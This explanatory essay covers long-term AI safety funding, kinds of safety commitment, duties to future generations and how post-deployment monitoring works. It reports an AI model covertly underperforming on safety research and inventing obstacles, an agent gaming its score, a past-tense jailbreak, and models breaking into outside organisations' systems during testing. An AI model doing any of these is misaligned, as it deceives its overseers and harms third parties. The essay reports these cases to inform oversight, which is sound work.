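# Long-term commitments by governments and companies to AI safety research and monitoring, and what is owed to future generations

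## What is promised, by whom, and to whom

Governments and AI companies have promised to fund AI safety research and to monitor AI systems once people are using them. Some of these commitments would have to last for decades to be effective. Some of their defenders appeal to an obligation to future generations, meaning people who do not yet exist. The subject therefore involves both the practical problem of how a company or state can commit itself to a course of action for many years and an old dispute in moral philosophy over whether anyone can owe them anything.

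The technology at issue is general-purpose AI, software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many different tasks, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. Few companies can afford to develop a leading system from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments.

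Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable of these models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines its scope more precisely, covering anyone who trains, or sets out to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Its heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

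### Why testing does not settle the matter

Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended, and to detect and limit the harm they could do. Much of it starts from a mismatch in training. Developers adjust a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, until the model does well on a mathematical objective such as predicting the next word of a text. They want a product that gives accurate and helpful answers, but the objective captures only part of that. So researchers study what a model will do when the objective and the developers' aims differ, which safeguards still work under pressure, and what inside the model produces a given answer. Bengio and colleagues wrote that, as of early 2026, researchers often could not trace how a particular input led to a particular output. They also could not give a quantitative assurance that a system would avoid a specific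 harmful behaviour, as engineers in older safety-critical industries often must.

Developers test their models before release, but a model can do well on these tests and still be unreliable or unsafe. Some tests measure the wrong thing. A multiple-choice exam, for example, may let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Other tests miss problems that appear in use. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers retrained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The retrained models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks (standardised tests) as more reliable models. Developers also can't anticipate everything users will try. Other researchers got past some models' safeguards by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

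*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a test may leave out the tools, users, permissions and incentives that shape a system's behaviour elsewhere, and that showing a system *can* do something reveals little about when it will. Models have also become better at telling tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports several incidents across the sector in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human help, did things during evaluations that their operators had not intended.

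Companies and governments have also promised post-deployment monitoring, which is the continuing collection and analysis of evidence about how an AI system behaves, and what it causes, once it is in use. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), monitoring is meant to let people know whether a system is doing what they intend and step in when it is not. AISI adds that many of the techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

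A critical safety incident is an event serious enough that a law requires the developer to report it to an authority. California's list includes a loss of control over a model that results in death or injury. It also includes a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. An external auditor is a person or body outside the company that checks whether its safety measures work as stated. Auditors are needed because the developer knows what went wrong during training and how the model did on internal tests, and outsiders mostly do not.

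A safety framework is a developer's published policy saying which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Usually, the company names a dangerous capability, such as being able to give someone with only basic technical training significant help in making a biological weapon. If tests show that a model has the capability or is close to it, the company must add protections against misuse and against theft of the weights. If it cannot add them in time, it holds the model back. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve frameworks then in existence. Nine contained conditions for halting deployment, eight contained conditions for halting development, and all twelve included provisions for their own revision.

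### Four kinds of undertaking

That last finding matters because people use the word "commitment" for things that vary widely in how binding they are. The four invented sentences below all describe the same safety measure, in which staff examine a sample of what a model has done for its users each week and look for signs of danger.

A company's statement of intent might read, *We believe in watching our models closely for as long as people use them.* This describes an attitude, which may be sincere, but if the company stops watching next year, it can say that its views have changed. Governments make such statements too. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that the country "remains committed" to strengthening research institutions, including AISI, but gave no sum or date.

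A policy that its author may revise is more exact. It might say, *Under version 2 of our framework, our staff examine a sample of each model's activity every week.* An outsider with enough access could check whether they did, but the company can drop the sentence from version 3 without breaking any promise. Companies routinely revise their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards. Revisions have both strengthened and weakened frameworks. In July 2026, Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a group that has long pressed for strong action on AI risk, had found four leading developers weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause at danger thresholds.

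A promise is made to someone, as in *We promise the hospitals using our model that we will examine a sample of its activity every week until the last of them stops using it.* The hospitals can complain if the company breaks this promise, and only they can release the company from it. If the promise is in a contract, they can also go to court. The accord that six US companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is closest to a promise that no court can enforce. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe it as voluntary, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it part of a self-regulatory approach.

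A legal duty binds a company whether or not it consents. For example, a law might require a developer to examine a sample of each model's activity every week, and allow the Attorney General to seek a penalty for each week missed. The developer could not end that duty by changing its mind, but the legislature could by amending or repealing the law.

| Kind of undertaking | Who can end it | Who can act on a breach |
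|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | Its author, at any time | Nobody; critics can point to it |
| Revisable policy | Its author, by publishing a new version | Nobody by right, unless a law requires compliance |
| Promise to someone | The recipient | The recipient, in court if there is a contract |
| Legal duty | The legislature, or a court that strikes it down | The authority that the law names |

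Real arrangements mix these. California's law places a legal duty on large frontier developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must address a list of topics, but the developer largely chooses what it contains and may change it materially if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that had written the weekly check into its framework would have to carry it out, but it could probably also delete the check, explain why, and remain within the law. The California Legislature mainly wanted information. It found that voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient across developers, and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory.

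The person who receives a promise need not be the person who benefits from it. Suppose two parents agree to save money for a child they hope to have. The child would benefit, but each parent made the promise to the other, so together they can cancel it. Commitments about AI and future generations have the same structure. A company may promise a government that it will monitor its models for the sake of people born in 2100, and the government can release the company from that promise without those people ever being asked.

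### Why commitments and not single decisions

A company decides once whether to release a model, while customers, rivals and regulators watch. But it must decide every year whether to continue or stop funding the monitoring of that model, and the same is true of a research programme that may take a decade to yield anything.

Each time a commitment comes up for renewal, the incentives weigh against renewing it. Salaries, computing time and delayed releases cost money now, while much of the benefit is in preventing later harm to other people. Bengio and colleagues argue that private companies have less reason to invest in preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Competition weakens the incentive further, since a developer that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to one that does not.

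Societies can ordinarily correct such a bias because people harmed by a bad decision can vote against the government, buy from someone else, sue, or protest, but people who do not exist yet can do none of these. Many others speak on their behalf, but unborn people have no votes or business to withhold from a minister or company that ignores those advocates.

Some monitoring also helps people right away, such as when a team catches a fraud, and developers have selfish reasons to avoid scandals and lawsuits. When harms arrive quickly and are easy to trace to their source, self-interest and ordinary law may provide much of the protection needed. Commitments are useful where these are not enough, which is the case for slow harms, rare catastrophes, and research that will mostly benefit others.

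Binding long-term commitments can also become outdated. Legislation typically takes years, while the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, and Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. A company that had bound itself in 2023 to run one particular test for thirty years might by now be running a useless one. Every framework provides for its own revision, which is not objectionable in itself. But a developer can use the same clause because it has learned something or because it has fallen behind a competitor, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell which.

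### Future people, near and remote

"Future generations" includes people whose lives will overlap with those of people now alive and people whose lives will not. A child born in 2040 will be 20 in 2060, when an official who is 30 today will be 64 and perhaps still in office. That child may one day vote against the official, sue a company that still exists, or ask a parent to explain today's decisions. People born in 2300 will never be alive at the same time as anyone who made those decisions. They can judge the decisions but cannot help or harm the people who made them. An argument based on mutual benefit or family affection may therefore apply only to the first group. Both groups raise the non-identity problem, which is that a policy that worsens future lives may also determine who is born.

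In climate policy or nuclear waste storage, "long-term" means generations, but for AI some of the decisive period may be a matter of years. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI systems began to speed up AI research itself. By December, AISI described AI systems as already in use for that purpose. If advanced AI arrives soon, many of the people it affects first are alive now, and a ten-year promise may cover the years when that promise matters most.

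The effects could last far longer. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are a small but solid example. Nobody can recall such a model once it is released, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than if it ran on the developer's own computers. Whether anything about AI will still matter in five hundred years is a guess, but some choices certainly cannot be undone.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in Geneva on 6 July 2026 that people now living may be "the last generation able to set the terms" for how human beings live alongside machines. He was opening the first Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance, a meeting open to every UN member state. The full text of his speech is in the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*.

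In this striking line, Guterres describes the power of the living but does not mention a debt to the unborn. To infer one, a listener has to assume that power over people who cannot answer back brings obligations, and that the terms, once set, will stay set. Guterres gave some reasons to think they will. He said that certain lines "cannot be uncrossed", and that the concentration of computing power and talent in a few companies and countries hardens the longer others wait. But later generations have torn up plenty of arrangements that their ancestors thought permanent, so he was right to say "may".

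Guterres's practical request had a much shorter timescale. At a summit in Barbados in November, he urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Such a framework would be only the start of an undertaking, and judging any such undertaking means asking three questions. What would the research and monitoring require in money, people, access and time? What, if anything, do people now alive owe to those who will live with the results, and how much should that weigh against present needs? What would ensure that the promise is kept once it has become expensive and the people who made it have moved on?

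## What sustained safety research needs

Suppose that five rival AI companies could all use a new method for catching models that deceive their users. The method would cost $10 million to develop and would save each company $4 million in accidents and lawsuits. Together they would save $20 million, but no company would develop it alone, because it would spend $10 million to save $4 million. Each would rather wait for another to pay. Much safety research presents the same problem. Economists call such research a public good, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for others, and that its producer can't easily keep others from using it.

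Inventors usually get around this problem with patents or secrecy, which let them charge for what they have made. Secrecy works badly for safety research because outsiders cannot check a secret safeguard, and a rival without it may cause an accident that hurts people far beyond its customers. Governments face a similar problem, since research that one country pays for also protects people in countries that paid nothing.

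Companies will still pay for some safety research, because customers want models that follow instructions and protect confidential data. The shortfall will probably be worst for research that produces nothing anyone can sell, such as an estimate of how often a rare failure occurs or a finding that a popular safeguard does not work.

Companies also put some money into shared work. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services support the Alignment Project, an international fund led by AISI. It pays for alignment research, the part of safety research aimed at making AI systems act as people intend. OpenAI's share is £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Mia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said in the same announcement that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions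 and approaches". These contributions are consistent with the public-good argument, which predicts only that they will be too small.

### Money that outlasts a budget year

A research group may need a year to hire people and build its tools before it learns anything, and some of its ideas will fail. If its grant lasts only a year, it has good reason to choose questions that will produce a publishable result before the next application.

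Canada's contribution to the Alignment Project is short-term. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four projects that will each receive $165,000 for one year, with a possible second. The grants come from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation supported by governments and private donors. One recipient, Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta, wants to estimate failure rates too low for ordinary testing to reveal. A year is enough to start this work, but researchers will have to repeat the estimates as the models change.

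In the United States, Congress normally funds an agency in two steps. An authorising law creates or continues the agency, defines its job, and often names a sum that Congress may give it each year. An appropriation then permits the agency to spend money, usually for a single fiscal year beginning on 1 October. A six-year authorisation therefore guarantees no money. It makes later appropriations easier to argue for, but Congress still has to vote for each of them.

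The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, is at an early stage of this process. It tests models and develops voluntary standards, and is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), so the center could lawfully receive less. NIST's AI work as a whole had a minimum instead. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill* quotes an instruction to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement.

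On 25 June 2026 the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, as Roll Call reported. He withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. He also withdrew another to remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

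Congress has not settled the appropriation for 2027. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies report* (2026) recommends up to $15 million for the centre. Part of that would have to pay for a grant programme on securing AI chips and verifying where they are, so the increase for testing models would be less than $5 million. The report also recommends cutting NIST's total budget by $547 million, to $1.3 billion. It accompanies a bill that the committee sent to the full House on 15 May. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST in general terms.

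A laboratory that depends on annual federal appropriations can't safely promise anyone a five-year post. Fiscal 2027 began in October, and agencies have been running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. On 19 November, the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described the funding levels and the conditions attached to them as unsettled. The foundation, which campaigns for research funding, also noted growing concern in Congress that agencies were not spending money already appropriated.

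British funding has grown faster. The Alignment Project had just over £15 million when it opened in July 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). By February 2026 it had over £27 million for about 60 projects in eight countries, an average of about £450,000 each. On 24 October the government promised AISI an additional £120 million, as part of a package set out in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury gave a yearly figure for its research on jobs but did not say how many years AISI's money would cover, so the annual increase in AISI's funding is unclear.

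AISI also got this money in the year its parent department ceased to exist. The department existed until 2026, and three others now share its responsibilities, according to the UK government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* page. It is a good sign that the institute's funding grew despite the reorganisation. But ministers were still keen on AI security at the time, and continuity will be harder to maintain when they lose interest.

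All these sums are small beside the industry they concern. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). At that rate, Anthropic needed about 80 minutes to take in $10 million, the ceiling for the US centre meant to test the whole sector's products. But revenue is not spare cash, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. The comparison also doesn't show what Anthropic spends on safety or how much the centre ought to have. Obernolte wanted ten times the current ceiling but admitted he was guessing.

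### Computing power, access, people and freedom to publish

Many safety experiments require training or running a large model many times, which takes a lot of computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, out of about $9.7 billion in total expenses. By contrast, DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that the Alignment Project was offering up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. Obernolte has warned that as computing needs grow, advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies". The House science committee voted 29 to 0 for his bill to make permanent a shared national computing resource for researchers.

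Inside companies, safety teams compete for the same chips as teams building the next product, which is why OpenAI's 2023 pledge to its safety researchers was for a share of computing power. Developers often give outside researchers computing power or the use of their models instead of money. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in support for a new British laboratory on AI and biological threats, but this consists of resources and services, not cash grants, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Such support is useful, but it can't pay salaries, and it ties the research to the donor's models.

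Researchers also need access to models that the public cannot yet use. A safeguard that works on last year's downloadable model may fail on this year's best one, and a test after release comes too late to affect the decision to release. Some experiments also require changing the model. To learn whether a dangerous ability survives safety training, for example, researchers may have to retrain the model, so the developer must let them alter its weights or do it for them. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". That wording suggests that AISI negotiated its access, in which case a company may later decline to renew it.

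Skilled staff are scarce. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes human researchers as the bottleneck in alignment, with far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Public bodies have to recruit from the companies they test. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes an AISI staffed by former OpenAI and Google employees. The article opens with four AISI experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax, first by asking in various ways and then with a custom algorithm. People who can write such an algorithm have other job offers, so an institute with uncertain funding will tend to lose them first.

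Finally, researchers must be free to publish results that their funders dislike. A finding that a safeguard fails may delay a launch or embarrass a minister, and a researcher who expects to lose a grant over it may never run the experiment. It helps to agree the right to publish in the contract, before anyone knows the result, with narrow exceptions such as instructions for making a weapon. The Alignment Project takes money from companies whose products its researchers may criticise. Its advisory board is mostly academics, which puts some distance between donors and researchers, although one member works at Google DeepMind.

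Government funding brings pressures of its own. The Stand Up for Science Foundation noted that a Senate draft expressed alarm at the dismissal of the entire National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, a major US funder of basic research. A researcher with several independent funders is less vulnerable to these pressures than one who relies on a single company or government.

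### What companies spend on safety

Company accounts don't show how much is spent on safety, because they classify spending by what it bought. Epoch AI divided the costs of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai, into computing for research and development, other computing, staff, and other costs. For Anthropic, it had to rely on press reports and could not separate staff from other costs. Although Minimax and Z.ai had published detailed financial documents for their stock-market listings in January 2026, Epoch AI's breakdown has no line for safety at any of the three companies.

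A line between safety research and product development would be hard to draw. Suppose an engineer spends a month training a model to stop inventing medical facts. This makes the model safer and easier to sell to hospitals. The company could count the month as safety research, count it as product development, or split it evenly between the two. If it had promised to spend a tenth of its budget on safety, it would be tempted to count the whole month as safety research.

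Outsiders have also tried to measure safety effort from what companies publish. One informal count covered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, published by the end of 2025. It used a language model to estimate from each title whether the work was about safety, capabilities or something else, then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time. Anthropic's share had fallen markedly, while OpenAI's had risen and DeepMind's had risen slightly. The margins of error for the three companies overlapped or nearly did.

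This is weak evidence of how much effort companies put into safety research. Anthropic publishes much of its safety work on a separate site that the count left out, and a reader pointed to more than a dozen posts that appear only there, so the apparent decline may be an artefact. DeepMind publishes a lot of work in other sciences, which lowers its safety share but has little to do with how it develops language models. Companies also don't publish most of the research that improves their leading models, so the count can't show what share of all their research is about safety. It also gives a short note the same weight as a year-long project.

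A headcount avoids some of these problems. In a March column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Parmy Olson (2026) suggested, from a rough estimate of the companies' staffing, that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. She described investment in safety roles as "looking like a rounding error" beside the money spent on making systems more powerful.

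Even if the estimate is off by a factor of two, the imbalance she describes would be large. But any headcount depends on who counts as a safety worker. It may leave out an engineer who works on safeguards under a general job title, and include someone with "safety" in their title who mostly handles spam. A headcount also doesn't measure computing power, and a team of ten with thousands of chips may achieve more than a team of fifty without them.

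To make a promise about safety spending verifiable, a company could define in advance which projects count, record the staff time and computing power each one uses, and let an external auditor inspect the records.

### Whether AI can do the research

If AI systems could do safety research, the shortage of people might matter much less. In an experiment earlier in 2026, Wen and colleagues gave AI agents the open problem of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. This matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Nine agents working in parallel beat the human researchers, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 1 means the strong model does as well as it would if trained on correct answers.

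Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that the work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. At that price, the US centre's $10 million would buy about 450,000 agent-hours of research. Someone could reasonably ask why a government should fund human researchers for twenty years if it could soon buy their work so cheaply.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) also supports this view. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten known failures to work on, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed and tested training methods and data, and tried to improve several safety scores at once without making the model less capable. The agents significantly reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a test they had not seen, in long simulated conversations, and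 on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents human ideas to start with did not help.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. If a model had started at 60 out of 100, the agents would have raised it to 94 and the humans to 68. The difference is large, although the comparison somewhat favors the agents because they could test and revise their methods repeatedly, while the human figure appears to be an average over ideas that researchers had proposed.

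All ten failures already had public tests, which gave the agents a score to improve. Before agents can work on a new failure this way, someone has to notice it, describe it precisely and build a test that a model can't pass by a trick. The result therefore gives long-term funders a reason to shift some money from people who try out fixes for well-understood problems to people who find new problems and keep the tests up to date.

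Those people would also have to decide which research is worth doing, and AI systems are still poor at this. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had experienced researchers compare safety research proposals, discuss their disagreements and then revise their scores. They kept only the 92 pairs for which the researchers reported strong confidence in their judgements. They estimated that an experienced researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

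With only 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would score 60% or more a few times in every hundred attempts, so even that modest success may be partly luck. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two scored near chance and one scored below it. This ability does not seem to have improved along with the models' other skills.

A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that the judges had too little information to form a considered opinion. The test also measures agreement with experts, who might be wrong about which proposals are good. Both objections weaken the case that models have bad judgement, but neither gives a funder a reason to rely on models' judgement. For now, a programme that wants good research directions in ten years should keep experienced people and train their successors, because it can't quickly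 replace them after letting them go.

The results of automated research are also hard to check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that such research could lead people to believe that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage the work. A safety assessment combines many findings, some of which are hard for people to verify. If agents produce findings faster than people can check them, mistakes may accumulate unnoticed. This has already happened on a small scale. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* presents three case studies from the non-profit Arcadia Impact, and in one of them an informed human reviewer failed to notice that an agent had gamed its score.

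An agent may also do worse work than it could. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. It did not disclose that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this.

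The drop coincided with ethical doubts on the model's part. Some tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards a model for successful behaviour, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

If the same gap held across all of a funder's projects, the funder would get about five-eighths of the work it could have had, and the reports would not show that anything was missing. A long-term research budget therefore has to pay for people to repeat some of the agents' work and compare the results for every new model, however cheap the agents become. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap, so a funder who checked only that model would have missed the problem in its successor.

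## What monitoring after release consists of

Monitoring after release is meant to routinely catch problems like GPT-6 Astra's poor safety work, without relying on staff to notice something odd. People record what a system does, detect possible problems, sort the serious ones from the trivial, report them to someone who can act, correct the system, and check that the correction worked.

Suppose a hospital buys a small software company's application for writing discharge summaries. The application sends each patient's notes to a frontier developer's model, which runs on a cloud provider's computers. After the developer updates the model, some summaries leave out drug allergies.

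When a hospital uses an AI model to summarize patient notes, nobody can investigate an error unless someone has kept the original notes, the summary, and the model's version number. A pharmacist has to notice that a summary disagrees with a patient's chart, or an automatic check has to flag it. Someone must then decide how serious the error is, since one garbled file needs a phone call but a fault affecting every patient with a penicillin allergy is an emergency. The hospital tells the software company, which tells the developer, and in the most serious cases a law may set a deadline for telling an authority.

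The developer can go back to the old version while it repairs the new one, but the hospital must also find the patients who already have a wrong summary at home. Finally, engineers run the failed cases through the repaired model, and hospital staff compare new summaries with charts for some weeks in case the model now adds false allergies instead of omitting real ones.

### Who holds the evidence

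No organisation in this story could do all of that alone. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) maps what each participant knows about an AI system in use. The table applies the same idea to the hospital.

| Who | What they can see | What others lose if they do not share it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Changes to the model, test results, complaints from many customers | The hospital can't tell that an update caused its problem |
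| Cloud provider | How much each customer uses the model, and sometimes the text itself | Nobody can turn a number of failures into a failure rate |
| Business customer | What job the model does, and what staff complain about | The developer may not know that its model writes medical summaries |
| User | Whether the output was right, and what happened next | A plausible error looks like a success in everyone else's records |
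| State | Health and employment statistics, reports from each industry's regulator | Companies can't see harm that shows up only across many customers |

The patient is missing from the table because she may not know that AI wrote her summary. If she has an allergic reaction, she has no reason to report it as an AI failure.

One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI develops the model behind ChatGPT and also runs the application, so it can see much more of what happens there than it could in the hospital. When several companies are involved, they often promise confidentiality in their contracts, and each has reasons to keep quiet about its failures.

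Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argued in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that governments should bring these fragments together by linking three kinds of information: which applications and industries use a model, what people do with each application, and what incidents and wider effects follow.

Suppose a regulator receives 20 reports of allergies missing from summaries written by one application and 5 reports for another. If the first application wrote 2 million summaries and the second wrote 100,000, the second has a rate of reports five times as high, at 50 per million compared with 10. To calculate these rates, the regulator has to link the reports from hospitals to the totals from the software companies or the cloud provider. It also needs to know which model each application uses, because two applications with the same fault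 may use the same model.

Stein and colleagues suggested that governments start by asking for a few kinds of data, including the number of users, the volume of use by industry and region, the purpose of requests, and how far applications let a model use tools such as a web browser. As a precedent, the UK's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it compel businesses to answer surveys. Voluntary requests are more flexible than compulsory ones, but they may give a government an unrepresentative picture because some companies will share more than others.

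Linked data would not establish what caused a harm. Hospitals that buy the application may be busier than others, and busy hospitals make more mistakes anyway, so a regulator would have to compare similar hospitals or the same hospital before and after. Experience in other industries is encouraging but mixed. Stein and colleagues noted that accident investigation had sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries. They also thought it hard to predict which reporting process would work best, so they recommended starting with an inexpensive one and adjusting it.

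### What practitioners find missing

In March 2026 NIST published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), a report on the state of this work. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) began with 23 papers and a draft list of categories. They then held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for 33 federal experts, one for 26 outside experts, and a larger one with 157 attendees. The collection of papers grew to 87, and two reviewers sorted the attendees' remarks by theme.

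They arrived at six categories of monitoring, which are easiest to understand in the hospital:

- **Functionality:** whether the summaries are still accurate.
- **Operational:** whether the service stays available and fast enough to use.
- **Human factors:** how doctors work with it, including whether they have stopped reading summaries before signing them.
- **Security:** whether someone could attack the system or misuse it.
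- **Compliance:** whether it obeys the law, such as the rules on patient records.
- **Large-scale impacts:** what it does to people and society more widely, such as whether young doctors still learn to write a summary themselves.

All six lacked trusted standards. Attendees said it was often unclear what to measure and what to do when a measurement looked wrong. Even a basic accuracy check needs known right answers, which for live use are often late, expensive or unavailable. Logs may be scattered over many computers. Organisations also struggled to pay for monitoring and to hire people who could do it.

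Information sharing was another weak point. Attendees did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary software vulnerability, and existing incident databases each use their own criteria. Some attendees complained that incident monitoring relies too much on news coverage. Attendees had also not agreed on who should do the monitoring or who should fix the problems found.

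This is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't show how often monitoring fails. The workshops drew people interested in the subject, and some topics may have come up often only because they were popular. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the papers, which Rao and colleagues took as a possible sign that researchers had neglected the topic. Their search for papers also ended in June 2025, before companies began disclosing the incidents of 2026.

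### Counting failures that almost never happen

Suppose a developer wants to show that a serious failure occurs in fewer than one in a million uses, and it monitors *n* uses without seeing one. If the true rate were exactly one in a million and uses were independent, the chance of seeing no failure would be (1 − 0.000001)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *n* reaches about three million, so a developer that sees no failure in that many uses can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a million. If it sees one failure, it needs about 4.7 million uses in total for the same confidence.

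A service with a billion conversations a week handles three million in half an hour. But the calculation holds only if someone would notice every failure. If people notice one failure in a hundred, the developer needs about 300 million uses for the same confidence, and if they notice none, no number of uses is enough. The uses also have to resemble future ones. A developer learns little from three million ordinary chats about what a determined attacker could do, and can't simply carry over the old count after a major update. Even a rate just under one in a million would mean almost 1,000 failures a week at a service of this size.

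Finding the failures is harder than counting the uses. Suppose one conversation in ten million is serious, for example because a user is getting real help with a weapon. A billion conversations a week then include 100 serious ones. If an automatic detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it misses ten serious conversations and raises 90 true alerts and about a million false ones, so roughly one alert in 11,000 is real. If a person takes two minutes to check each alert, the developer needs more than 800 full-time reviewers.

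Developers can reduce reviewers' workload by checking in stages. Suppose a developer runs a slower, more thorough detector on every alert, and it keeps 90% of the true alerts and dismisses 99% of the false ones. That would leave 81 real cases among about 10,000 false alarms, which nine reviewers could handle, but the developer would miss 19 serious cases instead of ten.

OpenAI monitors its models' behavior inside the company in stages like these. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes that read a model's internal activity, then a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation, and people.

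In the one-detector example, the ten missed cases are among 999 million conversations that raised no alert. A reviewer who read a random million of those would have about a 1% chance of finding one. A developer therefore can't confirm by random sampling that its detector catches 90% of serious cases. It has to test the detector on cases it already knows are bad and count how many the detector misses, which is why OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Planted cases may be easier to catch than real ones, so the true catch rate could be lower than the measured one.

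### When models left their test environments

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. This disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Axios's *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that three of its models had compromised systems belonging to three outside organisations. Meta also disclosed an incident.

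Anthropic's first search missed a batch of records. In August, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, the company found a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. Anthropic reported that the review found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe.

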